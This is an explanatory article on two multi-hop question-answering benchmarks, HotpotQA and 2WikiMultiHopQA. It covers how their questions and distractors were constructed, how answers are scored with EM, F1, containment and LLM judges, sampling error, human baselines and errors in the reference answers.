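# HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA: what two multi-hop question-answering benchmarks measure about reasoning

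## Multi-hop questions and how answers are scored

HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA are collections of questions about Wikipedia, used to test whether a computer system can combine facts from separate articles. Researchers call questions that require this "multi-hop". *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced about 113,000 questions written by paid crowd workers. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Xanh Ho and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions a program built from templates. Both were still in regular use in late 2026, mostly to test language models that search a body of text before answering.

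One HotpotQA question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album *Apple* came out. Two Wikipedia paragraphs supply the answer. According to the paragraph titled "Mother Love Bone", frontman Andrew Wood died days before the planned release of *Apple*, the band's debut album, but his earlier band isn't mentioned there. The paragraph titled "Return to Olympus" describes an album by Malfunkshun, whose lead singer was Wood, so the answer is Malfunkshun. Wood is the bridge entity because a reader has to work out his name, which isn't in the question, before looking up his earlier band.

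The example is a little easier than it looks. The "Return to Olympus" paragraph also mentions Wood's death and describes him as "later of Mother Love Bone", so a reader who had only that paragraph would probably guess Malfunkshun correctly. Much of the argument about these benchmarks is over how often one paragraph is enough to guess the answer.

Multi-hop questions were appealing in 2018 because many existing datasets required little reasoning. The best-known one, SQuAD (2016), paired each question with a single paragraph, and Yang and colleagues observed that a system could answer most of its questions by matching them to one sentence. TriviaQA and SearchQA supplied several documents per question, but a few neighbouring sentences were usually enough to answer it. Other datasets required several steps, but their makers derived the questions from databases of facts, which limited the topics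 they could cover.

### What counts as a hop

A hop is one step from a known entity to a fact about it, and the fact usually sits in one paragraph. The Malfunkshun question takes two: from Mother Love Bone to Wood, and from Wood to his former band. The word is looser than this in the wider literature. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, note that a hop can mean a move between documents in one dataset and between sections of a single long document in another. They propose a general definition. Given a question $q$ and a set of contexts $C$ (paragraphs, say), an answer $a$ is a multi-hop answer if

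$$\exists\, P = \{p_1, \dots, p_k\} \subseteq C, \quad k > 1, \quad P \models (a \text{ answers } q)$$

Some group $P$ of two or more contexts together entails the answer. The members of $P$, in order, form a reasoning chain, and each step in the chain is a hop.

Taken literally, the condition $k > 1$ does not exclude questions that a single context can answer, though that is its purpose. If one paragraph entails the answer, then that paragraph plus any other entails it too. The definition also needs to require that every member of $P$ be necessary. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) applies this requirement to a separate multi-hop test of 200 questions by withholding each piece of evidence in turn and keeping a question only if a language model then fails to answer it.

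### Four settings

A gold paragraph holds evidence needed for the answer. A distractor paragraph resembles the question but is not needed. The same question can be easy or hard depending on which paragraphs a system gets, and researchers use four main arrangements:

- In the distractor setting, the system gets ten paragraphs per question, gold and distractor mixed. For HotpotQA that means two gold and eight distractors in random order.
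- In the pooled-corpus setting, the system searches the combined paragraphs of a sample of questions. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) follows the common recipe of drawing 1,000 questions from a benchmark and using their gold and distractor paragraphs as the whole corpus.
- In the full-wiki setting, the system must find the evidence among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them in HotpotQA's version.
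- In the closed-book setting, the system gets the question alone and has to rely on what it learned in training.

Scores from different settings cannot be compared. Yang and colleagues tested the same trained model in two settings. Its F1 (a word-overlap score, defined below) was 58.99 in the distractor setting and 34.40 in the full-wiki setting, and they attributed most of the drop to the difficulty of finding both gold paragraphs. The pooled-corpus setting is much closer to the distractor setting than its description as "retrieval" might suggest, because a thousand questions with ten paragraphs each yield at most 10,000 paragraphs, and the gold ones are always among them.

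Many papers also change the set of documents the system works from. *PAIR* (2026) gives the system 40 documents per HotpotQA question, always including the gold ones. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) has systems search about 2% of English Wikipedia, picked by article title without regard to the questions. If a question needs two articles, the chance that both are in that 2% is roughly one in 2,500, so a low HotpotQA score there is very weak evidence about whether a model can join two facts.

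### Exact match and F1

Both benchmarks come with two automatic scores for answers (and with further ones for the supporting evidence). HotpotQA's scoring script, *hotpot evaluate v1*, first normalises the system's answer and the reference answer: it puts both in lower case and strips punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match, or EM, is then 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. F1 measures how many words they share:

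$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the system's answer}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The benchmark score is the average score over all questions, usually multiplied by 100. Under a special rule for yes/no questions, if the reference is "yes", any answer other than a bare "yes" scores zero, including "yes, they were". The current code of PyTerrier, a retrieval software library, has the same rule.

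In one 2WikiMultiHopQA example, the reference answer is "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter", which is six words after normalisation. The bridge entity is his son, also named John Cecil, the 6th Earl.

| System's answer | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter | 6 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 1.00 | 1 |
| The answer is John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter. | 6 | 6/8 | 6/6 | 0.86 | 0 |
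| John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter | 5 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.83 | 0 |
| John Cecil | 2 | 2/2 | 2/6 | 0.50 | 0 |

The third answer is wrong because it names the son, whom a system reaches if it stops after the first hop. It still earns 0.83, almost as much as the right answer in a full sentence and far more than the bare name. A system can therefore score well on F1 after stopping one hop early, but only if the bridge entity's name resembles the answer's, as happens with fathers and sons in the peerage. A system that stopped at "Andrew Wood" in the Malfunkshun question would score 0.

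Loosening exact match does not necessarily help. Mavi and colleagues describe a "partial match" rule that accepts an answer if its F1 is above 0.8, or above 0.6 when one string contains the other. That rule would accept the 6th Earl and reject "John Cecil".

### Containment and judges

Language models tend to answer in sentences, so a correct answer can fail exact match. Papers from 2025 and 2026 often report two other scores alongside exact match or in place of it. Containment accuracy is the share of responses that contain the reference string. Judge accuracy is the share that a second language model labels correct, typically when given the question, the reference and the response.

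*Agents-K1* (Cao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports both containment scores and scores from a GPT-4o-mini judge, and the two can differ widely. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a small Llama model working closed-book scores 33.6 by containment and 16.2 by the judge, likely because a rambling response can include the right string without giving it as the final answer, for instance by naming both candidates in a comparison. The judge's score can also be higher. On HotpotQA, closed-book GPT-3.5-turbo scores 33.4 by containment and 43.2 by the judge, presumably because it phrased some right answers differently from the reference.

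The choice of score can reverse a ranking. In the same 2WikiMultiHopQA results, LightRAG, which organises its documents as a graph, scores 6.6 points higher than plain retrieval of five passages on containment but 4.0 points lower on the judge's verdicts.

In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how closely different scoring methods match human judgment. Eight language models answered about 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, including HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and two of the researchers checked 1,288 of the answers by hand. Exact match had an average correlation of 0.22 with the human judgments. F1, converted to right or wrong at a cut-off of 0.5, reached 0.40. The best language model used as a judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.85.

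Much of the weakness of exact match (EM) comes from its sensitivity to format. On HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B had an EM of 7.1 and Gemma 2 9B an EM of 56.4, but the Qwen judge scored them at 84.6 and 88.7. The 49-point gap shrinks to about 4 points when the scorer can recognize a correct answer inside a full sentence. A large rise in EM after training on these benchmarks may therefore only mean that the model has learned to give shorter answers. Systems can also be designed to match the expected wording. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) describes a method that copies its answer from the source text, which keeps its EM close to its F1.

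Judges are less reliable on some kinds of answers. For job titles, the correlation between the Qwen judge and the human verdicts fell to 0.35, though on only 72 answers. One question asked which profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared. The reference answer was "actor", but a model listed five professions, and the judge marked the response correct while the human did not. This is a serious error in a multi-hop test, because the question required the model to pick out the shared profession. The human check also covered only 161 questions across the four datasets, with one person grading each answer. Still, *ListQA* (2026) found similarly strong agreement on a different factual benchmark, with a correlation of 0.965 between judge and human scores.

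"Accuracy" may also depend on whether a system is allowed to answer from memory when its search doesn't find enough information. *WFM* (2026) reports "Open" and stricter "Reject" scores for the same system, which are 89.6 and 84.3 on HotpotQA and 90.2 and 82.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

### How many questions, and how much error

HotpotQA's development set has 7,405 questions and 2WikiMultiHopQA's has 12,576. Running a large language model over all of them several times is expensive, so many papers use a sample, often 500 or 1,000. If a system answers a proportion $p$ of $n$ randomly drawn questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

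$$\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest when $p$ is one half. *Demystifying deep search* gives it as 6.9 points for 200 questions. The same formula gives these margins for several 2026 papers:

| Work | Questions | Context | Margin at a score of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* | 500 (HotpotQA) | 2% slice of Wikipedia | ±4.4 |
| *PAIR* | 600 (HotpotQA) | 40 documents | ±4.0 |
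| *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* | 1,000 from each | pooled corpus | ±3.1 |
| *Track, Rank, Crack* | 7,405 (HotpotQA) | distractor | ±1.1 |
| *Track, Rank, Crack* | 12,576 (2WikiMultiHopQA) | distractor | ±0.9 |

At a score of 80, the margin for 1,000 questions shrinks to 2.5 points. F1 can take values between 0 and 1 on each question, so its margin is at most what the formula gives.

When two systems are compared on separate samples of 1,000 questions, the margin on the difference between them is about 4.4 points. If they answered the same 1,000 questions, the margin is smaller, because only the questions on which they disagree matter. If they disagree on 100, for example, it is about 2 points. Many published leads are smaller than 2 points. The system of Cao and colleagues leads its nearest rival on HotpotQA by 0.6 points of containment accuracy, which would be six questions in a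 sample of 1,000. *LMMR* (2026) handles this better than most, using all 7,405 HotpotQA questions and repeatedly resampling them to give intervals for the differences between systems.

To represent a whole benchmark, a random sample also has to be drawn from all of its question types. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) uses 1,000 HotpotQA questions, all of them bridge questions, which link two paragraphs through a bridge entity. It leaves out HotpotQA's comparison questions, which name two entities and compare them, so its results cover only part of the benchmark and aren't comparable to scores on the usual mix.

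These margins don't account for errors in the benchmark itself. Ho and colleagues drew 200 questions for their human check, 50 from each dataset, and discarded 39 of them, about one in five, because the reference answer was wrong. They don't report how many came from each dataset, so the rate for HotpotQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA alone could be much higher or lower.

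## How HotpotQA's questions and distractor paragraphs were made

For every HotpotQA question, Yang and colleagues chose a pair of Wikipedia paragraphs, showed it to a paid worker and asked for a question that took both to answer. In pilot studies they had given workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but for most sets it was hard to think of a sensible question that joined them. They therefore focused much of the design on choosing the pairs.

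### Choosing the pairs

Yang and colleagues built a directed graph from the English Wikipedia of 1 October 2017, with an edge from article *a* to article *b* wherever *a*'s opening paragraph links to *b*. A link usually reflects a relation between two things, which a worker can use to write a question. Their example is "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", with Thom Yorke as the bridge entity.

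Many links are useless for writing multi-hop questions. Articles often link to countries they have little in common with, and few workers could write a good question about the IPv4 internet protocol. So the researchers restricted *b* to a curated set of pages. They sampled linked pairs from each of 591 categories in Wikipedia's lists of popular pages, checked by hand whether each pair allowed a multi-hop question, and kept the categories where most pairs did.

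Comparison questions needed a different source, because two things worth comparing often don't link to each other. The researchers therefore compiled 42 lists of similar entities, such as the highest mountains on Earth. Two entries from the same list make a natural comparison, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams.

A program then drew the pairs as follows:

1. With probability 0.75 it drew a bridge pair. It picked a page *b* at random from the curated set, then picked one of the links into *b* at random. The worker saw the opening paragraphs of *a* and *b*.
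2. Otherwise it drew a comparison pair. It picked one of the 42 lists, with longer lists more likely to come up, and took two entries at random. A further random draw decided whether the worker had to write a yes/no question or one whose answer appears in the text.
3. In either case, the worker also marked the sentences that determine the answer. These are the supporting facts.

HotpotQA includes yes/no questions to make readers use both articles. For example, a reader who has only the Iron Maiden article can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", but needs both articles to answer "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?"

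Bridge pairs had no such safeguard. The program made sure that one paragraph linked to the other, but workers could still name the linked article in the question. In the Malfunkshun question, the link must run from "Return to Olympus" to "Mother Love Bone", because the Mother Love Bone paragraph mentions neither the album nor Malfunkshun. The question names Mother Love Bone, and the entity a reader has to identify is Andrew Wood, who is not the title of either paragraph. HotpotQA's "bridge" label records how the program drew the pair, and questions with that label vary a good deal in the reasoning they require.

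### The workers

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and wrote their questions in a chat-style interface. They had to use complete names so that most questions would make sense to someone who hadn't seen the two paragraphs.

Yang and colleagues paid one bonus to the workers who had written the most questions and another based on how many questions a worker wrote per hour. Neither bonus depended on whether a question needed both paragraphs, which may help to explain why some of the most productive workers turned in mostly single-hop questions.

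Workers marked only sentences as supporting facts, but an answer can also come from an article's title, as Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) point out in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*. For some questions, the marked sentences may therefore not contain the answer.

### Sorting the questions by difficulty

The result was 112,779 valid questions, which the researchers sorted in two passes before dividing them into training and test data.

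Yang and colleagues first looked for single-hop questions by checking workers rather than every question. They read roughly three to ten questions by each of the top contributors, who had written more than 70% of the data. If an overwhelming share of those questions needed only one paragraph, they moved everything that worker had written into a set called *train-easy*, which holds 18,089 questions. This method will have moved some genuine multi-hop questions too, and it missed any single-hop questions by workers who usually wrote multi-hop ones or who wrote too little to be checked.

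For the second pass, the researchers built a question-answering model based on the best designs of the time and ran three-fold cross-validation on the remaining 94,690 questions. They split the questions into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, and rotated the parts so that every question was tested without being used in training. The model answered 56,814 questions (60%) correctly with high confidence, and these became *train-medium*. The development and test sets come only from the other 37,876.

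| Set | Questions | Which questions |
|---|---|---|
| train-easy | 18,089 | all questions by workers who wrote mostly single-hop ones |
| train-medium | 56,814 | those the 2018 model answered correctly and confidently |
| train-hard | 15,661 | a random part of the rest |
| development | 7,405 | a random part of the rest |
| test, distractor setting | 7,405 | a random part of the rest |
| test, full-wiki setting | 7,405 | a random part of the rest |

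The distractor and full-wiki settings have different test questions, because sharing them would have revealed the gold paragraphs for the full-wiki setting. The test answers are not public. Schuff and colleagues note that researchers have to submit a system to the leaderboard to get a test score, so much published work reports scores on the development set instead.

Because of this sorting, training questions are easier on average than test questions, with 83% of them in the easy and medium sets. The easier questions still help with training. In a version of the baseline trained without supporting facts, leaving out *train-easy* lowered development F1 from 56.2 to 55.1, and leaving out *train-medium* as well lowered it to 43.6. Some of that second drop must be due to the smaller amount of data, since only a sixth of the training data remained.

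The 2018 baseline scores are also lower than they would be on a random sample of the workers' questions. Yang and colleagues selected development questions that a model of this design had answered wrongly or with low confidence, then reported the same design's score on them. That selection accounts for part of the gap they found between machines and people.

### What reasoning the questions need

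The researchers manually classified 100 questions from the development and test sets and another 100 from *train-medium* and *train-hard* combined.

| Reasoning needed | Example | Development and test | Training (medium and hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: identify a bridge entity, then look up a fact about it | The current team of the player who was MVP of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic | 42% | 38% |
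| Comparison of two entities | Whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members | 27% | 20% |
| Intersection: find the entity with several stated properties | The former Pittsburgh Pirate nicknamed "The Cobra" | 15% | 29% |
| Property inferred through a bridge entity | The city of a Marine Corps unit, found from the air station where it is based | 6% | 2% |
| Other, with more than two supporting facts | The other towns that merged into the ward a Japanese retail chain takes its name from | 2% | 7% |
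| Single-hop | | 6% | 2% |
| Unanswerable | | 2% | 2% |

These percentages are rough because the samples are small. The 42% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The 27% for comparisons is probably a little high, because the baseline's exact-match scores, overall and for each label, imply that about 20% of development questions are comparisons.

The difference in intersection questions is large enough to take more seriously, and it fits with a separate check that found 32% of *train-medium* questions were of this kind. The 2018 model seems to have answered these questions easily, so the filter removed many of them from the test data. *Train-medium* did not have a higher share of single-hop questions, though, since the researchers judged 93.3% of it to be multi-hop, compared with 92.0% of the development set. So a 2018 model could confidently answer tens of thousands of questions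 that people had classed as multi-hop. It may have learned to combine facts or found ways to avoid doing so, and a hand count of question types can't show which.

The 6% single-hop figure covers only questions that one of the two paragraphs answers outright. It leaves out cases like the Malfunkshun question, where one paragraph is only enough for a good guess.

### How the distractors are chosen

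Yang and colleagues found each question's eight distractors by using the question as a search query over Wikipedia, with a method called bigram tf-idf. It treats a text as a collection of single words and adjacent word pairs, and gives each one a weight. In the textbook form, the weight of a term $t$ in paragraph $d$ is

$$w(t, d) = \text{count}(t, d) \times \log \frac{N}{n_t}$$

where $N$ is the number of paragraphs in the collection and $n_t$ is the number that contain $t$. A term that is common everywhere counts for almost nothing, while a rare pair such as "Love Bone" counts for a lot. The paragraphs that share the most weight with the question become the distractors.

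The method finds distractors using only the words in the question, which limits how confusing they are. For the Malfunkshun question, it tends to find other paragraphs about Mother Love Bone or about albums called *Apple*. It isn't especially likely to find paragraphs about other bands that Andrew Wood might have belonged to, because the question doesn't mention him. So the distractors are mainly plausible alternatives to the paragraph the question describes, and much less to the one a reader can find only after identifying the bridge entity.

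A few questions in the distractor setting are easier because they come with fewer than the usual ten paragraphs. Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026), in *XHotpotQA*, counted the paragraphs in the development file and found ten for 7,345 questions but only two to nine for the other 60, including 21 with no distractors. These 60 questions are under 1% of the set, so they barely affect an average score.

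### What the 2018 baseline shows about the settings

Yang and colleagues gave their baseline model the same development questions with different amounts of help:

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the supporting sentences | 67.0 |
| Only the two gold paragraphs | 63.6 |
| The gold paragraphs and eight distractors | 58.3 |
| Ten paragraphs found by search (full-wiki) | 34.4 |

Adding the distractors lowered the score by about 5 points, while moving to the full-wiki setting lowered it by 24. The settings in the last two rows are similar, because the full-wiki search also used bigram tf-idf and passed ten paragraphs to the same trained model. It first narrowed five million paragraphs to at most 5,000 by requiring more and more words in common with the question, then kept the ten best matches. Only 56% of gold paragraphs were in the top ten. Most of the drop in the full-wiki setting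 was on bridge questions, since a comparison question usually names both of the articles needed to answer it.

The distractor setting therefore mainly tests reading. It also tests selection, because the system has to identify which two of the ten paragraphs matter, but this was fairly undemanding even for a 2018 model, and current language models can easily read all ten at once. The setting hardly tests search, so a high score is little evidence that a system could have found the paragraphs itself.

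XHotpotQA tries to test reading and selection separately by making both harder. Barati and colleagues machine-translated HotpotQA's 15,661 hard training questions and all 7,405 development questions into a mixture of 24 languages. Each question is in the same language as its answer, but each paragraph's language is chosen at random, so answering a Portuguese question might require one Swedish and one Dutch paragraph. In 95.6% of the development questions, the gold paragraphs are in different languages.

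For the reading test, models received only the supporting sentences and one worked example. The best model, GPT-4o, reached an F1 of 50.8. For three other models, including GPT-4o mini, answer F1 was 10 to 16 points lower when the question and the gold paragraphs were in three different languages than when exactly one gold paragraph was in the question's language. For a model that selected supporting sentences from all ten paragraphs, the gap was only 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

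Barati and colleagues conclude that joining facts across languages is harder than finding them. That may be right, but the comparison is uneven because they trained the selecting model on mixed-language data from the same benchmark, while the three reading models had no such training. The best reading model they did train scored 55.6, up from 32.2 for the same base model without training. Their data also contain only 14 questions with all the relevant material in one language, too few to measure how much mixing languages lowers scores.

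### Human scores

HotpotQA's human score is 91.4 F1, and its "upper bound" is 98.8. Yang and colleagues didn't obtain these numbers by having people sit the test in the usual way, though people often cite them as the level a system has to beat.

At least three new workers answered each of 1,000 questions sampled from the development and test sets. The 91.4 comes from treating the question writer's original answer as the system's and scoring it against whichever new answer matched it best. The upper bound comes from scoring every worker's answer against all the others and keeping the highest result for each question. It reached 98.8, which means that on nearly every question at least two people gave almost the same answer.

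So the human score of 91.4 comes from people who wrote the questions, and each of their answers had at least three chances to match someone else's, whereas a system's answer is normally compared with a single reference answer. A newcomer answering development questions under the same conditions as a system might well score below 91.4, and a system that scores above it has not necessarily outperformed people.

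Workers agreed less about the evidence. The original worker and a new worker gave exactly the same answer and supporting sentences for only 52.3% of questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing the sentences is more subjective than answering.

### Errors in the questions and answers

Some defects are in HotpotQA's data files themselves. Barati and colleagues checked the 23,066 questions they had set out to translate and found 137 with a blank sentence in their paragraphs and five that mark a supporting sentence that doesn't exist. One of these points to sentence 902 of a five-sentence paragraph. These defects can cause software errors, but they affect well under 1% of the questions. The translation introduced far more, changing the number of sentences in at least one paragraph of 407 development questions.

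Bad questions and wrong reference answers matter more, and sorting by difficulty probably concentrated them in the test data. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question is classed as hard. If 1% of the 94,690 questions had wrong reference answers and the 2018 model matched none of them, those questions would make up 2.5% of the 37,876 classed as hard.

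In the most direct audit, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several language models a random sample of 250 HotpotQA questions and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected six reference answers (2.4%) and removed 66 questions (26%). These counts are minimums because they didn't inspect questions where every model agreed with the reference answer.

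Most of the 66 are not wrong in the ordinary sense. According to Vendrow and colleagues, the main problem with reading-comprehension questions was that many are so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer. They didn't count questions whose reference answer was merely too narrow. One question asks for the actress whom Ethel Houbiers dubs in French, and the reference answer is "Salma Hayek Pinault". The correct answer "Salma Hayek" gets an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.8.

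Six wrong references in 250 is far below the one in five that Ho and colleagues discarded across their four datasets. Either HotpotQA is cleaner than the other three, or the two teams used different criteria to distinguish wrong answers from bad questions.

After the clean-up, 24 language models answered the remaining 184 questions with the background paragraphs supplied. Each made at most ten mistakes, and OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made none. Vendrow and colleagues attribute 91% of the models' errors on the original sample to flaws in the benchmark. On average, each model made roughly 26 errors on the 250 questions, of which only two or three were the model's own. The inspectors may have blamed the benchmark slightly too often, because they looked only at questions that a model had failed and could have dismissed some hard but fair ones as ambiguous. Even so, by early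 2025 a typical model could score little higher than about 90% with the evidence supplied. Above that level, small differences between systems probably depend more on guessing what the question writer meant than on reasoning.

Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, applied a stricter standard when they adapted a subset of HotpotQA's bridge questions for search over 553 million web documents. Language-model agents checked each question for support and for rival answers, and one of the researchers reviewed the result. Of the 204 questions the team kept, 144 needed no change, 13 needed rewording, and 47 needed an extra detail to make the answer unique. These figures exclude the questions the team rejected.

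Some repairs corrected typing errors, such as "white sector of America" where the writer had meant "what sector". Other changes show how much a question can depend on its two paragraphs. One question was what award the physicist who identified the Rabi cycle won. The reference answer is the Nobel Prize, but Isidor Rabi won several awards, so Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues added a range of years. Another was how many times the author of *Negotiating with the Dead* has been shortlisted for the Booker Prize. The reference answer is five, which went out of date in 2019 when Margaret Atwood was shortlisted again for *The Testaments*, so the team dropped the question.

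Faults like these matter little in the distractor setting, where the supplied paragraphs date from 2017 and usually make the intended answer clear. They matter more when a system searches current text or answers from memory, because it can then be marked wrong for a correct answer based on information the question writer didn't have.

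## How 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions were generated

HotpotQA's workers read two paragraphs and wrote a question about them. A program wrote 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions from facts in a database. It picked facts that formed a chain or a comparison, checked that Wikipedia's text mentioned them, and put the names into a template. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* gives two reasons for this method. The team wanted every question to come with a complete reasoning path, and earlier studies had found that systems could answer many HotpotQA questions without multi-hop reasoning.

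### Wikidata triples

The database is Wikidata, which volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. It stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Douglas Jackson, place of birth, Montreal). The object can be an entity or a date. When the object of one triple is the subject of another, the two form a two-step chain, which a program can find by looking up the shared entity.

Wikidata entries also link to the Wikipedia article on the same entity. 2WikiMultiHopQA uses the opening summary of each article as the paragraph for that entity. Copies of both sites from around the start of 2020 provided 5,950,475 entities in 23,763 groups, such as humans and films. The triples determine the question and its answer, but a system being tested normally reads only the paragraphs. Many of the benchmark's errors occur where the triples and paragraphs disagree.

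### Comparison questions

One comparison question in the dataset is "Who lived longer, Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins?" The program makes such a question in four steps:

1. It picks two entities at random from the same group, in this case two people.
2. It lists the relations that Wikidata records for both, such as date of birth and date of death.
3. It checks that each value appears in that person's Wikipedia paragraph. Haecker's gives 4 June 1879 to 9 April 1945, and Watkins's gives 10 September 1875 to 16 May 1945.
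4. It picks a template at random, fills in the names and works out the answer. Haecker died at 65 and Watkins at 69, so the answer is Watkins.

The team made the templates by taking the 17,456 comparison questions in HotpotQA's training data, replacing the names with labels and adapting the resulting patterns by hand. The two benchmarks therefore share some phrasing, which matters for any claim that skill on one carries over to the other.

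The team also discarded templates that can produce questions answerable from one paragraph. They relied on a classification by Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, which has three classes:

- **Single-hop:** "Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers?" Either writer's paragraph settles it.
- **Context-dependent:** "Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines?" If the first is not a magazine, the answer is no, and the reader can stop there.
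- **Multi-hop:** any question about which of two people was born first, because it needs both dates.

The team reports removing the first two classes, but the dataset still includes questions about whether two things come from the same country, which Min and colleagues' rules class as context-dependent. Keeping them probably does little harm, since knowing one country doesn't tell a reader whether the other is the same.

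### Compositional questions

A compositional question follows a chain from a starting entity $e$, through a bridge entity $e_1$, to the answer $e_2$:

$$e \xrightarrow{\;r_1\;} e_1 \xrightarrow{\;r_2\;} e_2$$

*CONRAG* (Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues, 2026) reprints an example: "Where was the director of film Whispers (1990 Film) born?" The first triple is (Whispers, director, Douglas Jackson) and the second is (Douglas Jackson, place of birth, Montreal, Quebec). The question names the film and both relations, but not Jackson.

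Before using a chain, the program fetches the paragraph about $e$ and the paragraph about $e_1$ and applies four checks.

| Check | In the *Whispers* question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The first paragraph must mention $e_1$ | The film's paragraph names Jackson | A reader can find the bridge entity |
| The second paragraph must mention $e_2$ | Jackson's paragraph names Montreal | The answer is in the text |
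| The first paragraph must not mention $e_2$ | The film's paragraph doesn't name Montreal | The first paragraph alone can't supply the answer |
| The second paragraph must not mention $e$ | Jackson's paragraph doesn't name *Whispers* | A reader can't jump to it by looking for the film's title |

HotpotQA had no equivalent of the last two checks. The Malfunkshun question would have failed the fourth, because the paragraph that contains its answer also names Mother Love Bone, the band in the question.

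The checks only detect names, so they can't prevent an informed guess. For example, a paragraph that describes a film as Canadian passes the third check for a question whose answer is Montreal, even though it makes Montreal a better guess than Paris.

The team allowed 13 relations for the first step (including director, performer, father and founder) and 22 for the second (including date of birth, cause of death and employer). Combined with 15 kinds of starting entity, these relations gave 799 templates. The example used to define the type, "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?", could not have come from these templates, because "distributor" is not among the 13 first relations.

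To avoid ambiguity, the team dropped a question if Wikidata listed more than one object for the first step, as it would for a film with two directors. The rule they describe does not cover the second step, where relations such as "child" and "award received" often have several values. Any such question left in the dataset would have more than one correct answer, like HotpotQA's question about which award Isidor Rabi won.

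### Inference questions

Inference questions use the same kind of chain and the same checks, but a single relation word replaces the two relations. The program gets that word from a logical rule, for example:

$$\text{father}(a,b) \wedge \text{father}(b,c) \Rightarrow \text{paternal grandfather}(a,c)$$

If $b$ is the father of $a$, and $c$ is the father of $b$, then $c$ is the paternal grandfather of $a$. The question mentions only $a$ and the inferred relation, "paternal grandfather".

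One question in the dataset asks for the grandchild of Dambar Shah, a king of Gorkha who died in 1645. The triples are (Dambar Shah, child, Krishna Shah) and (Krishna Shah, child, Rudra Shah), and the rule is that a child's child is a grandchild. Dambar Shah's paragraph describes him as the father of Krishna Shah, and Krishna Shah's describes him as the father of Rudra Shah. Neither paragraph needs to contain the word "grandchild", so a system has to know that the word stands for two steps. The wording of the *Whispers* question includes both steps.

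The team started with the output of AMIE, a program that searches databases for such rules, and checked the rules by hand. They kept 28, 24 about family relations and four about doctoral students and their advisers. Some of the rules have exceptions. For example, one rule is that a person studied at the university where their doctoral adviser worked, but an adviser may have worked at several. In such cases, the team confirmed the conclusion in Wikidata before using it.

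Many other rules were of little use. A person's birthplace and the country it is in usually imply their nationality, but most biographies state the nationality outright, so the chain fails the third check. Family relations also tend to have several correct answers. A person may have many grandchildren, for example, so the team used a relation only when Wikidata recorded a single value for it. That is why the dataset has so few inference questions. It also means that "the grandchild" in a question is the only one Wikidata records, though the person may have had others.

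### Bridge-comparison questions

The last type joins two chains with a comparison. One question is whether the directors of the films *FAQ: Frequently Asked Questions* and *The Big Money* are from the same country. A system has to find that Carlos Atanes directed the first and John Paddy Carstairs the second, then that Atanes is Spanish and Carstairs British, and then answer no. This takes four gold paragraphs, one for each film and one for each director.

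These questions always start from films. The first relation is either director or producer, and the second is date of birth, date of death or country of citizenship, which gives only six combinations. The team wrote 62 templates for them by extending the ones for plain comparison questions. To keep the questions unambiguous, they used only films with a single director or producer.

### Distractors of the same type

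Each question comes with ten paragraphs. Like HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA uses bigram tf-idf to search for distractors, but it adds a second step. After retrieving the 50 closest paragraphs, it uses the entity types of the gold paragraphs to choose eight distractors from those 50, or six for a bridge-comparison question.

The reason is a weakness that Min and colleagues found in HotpotQA. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo was set up to protect. The answer is "pygmy chimpanzee", an old name for the bonobo. Because the question mentions a reserve, the search for distractors returned mostly paragraphs about other reserves and islands, so only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal. A reader can copy the former name from that paragraph without finding out what the reserve protects. This wouldn't work if several distractors were about animals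 with former names.

An experiment by Min and colleagues suggests how much protection this gives. Their model, which reads each paragraph separately and so cannot combine two, scored 67.1 F1 on HotpotQA. When they replaced the distractors with ones especially likely to mislead the model, its score fell to 46.8. When they also required the distractors to match the gold paragraphs in type, it fell to 40.7. But after they retrained the model on distractors chosen to mislead it, it scored 58.4 on the type-matched ones, recovering about two-thirds of the loss.

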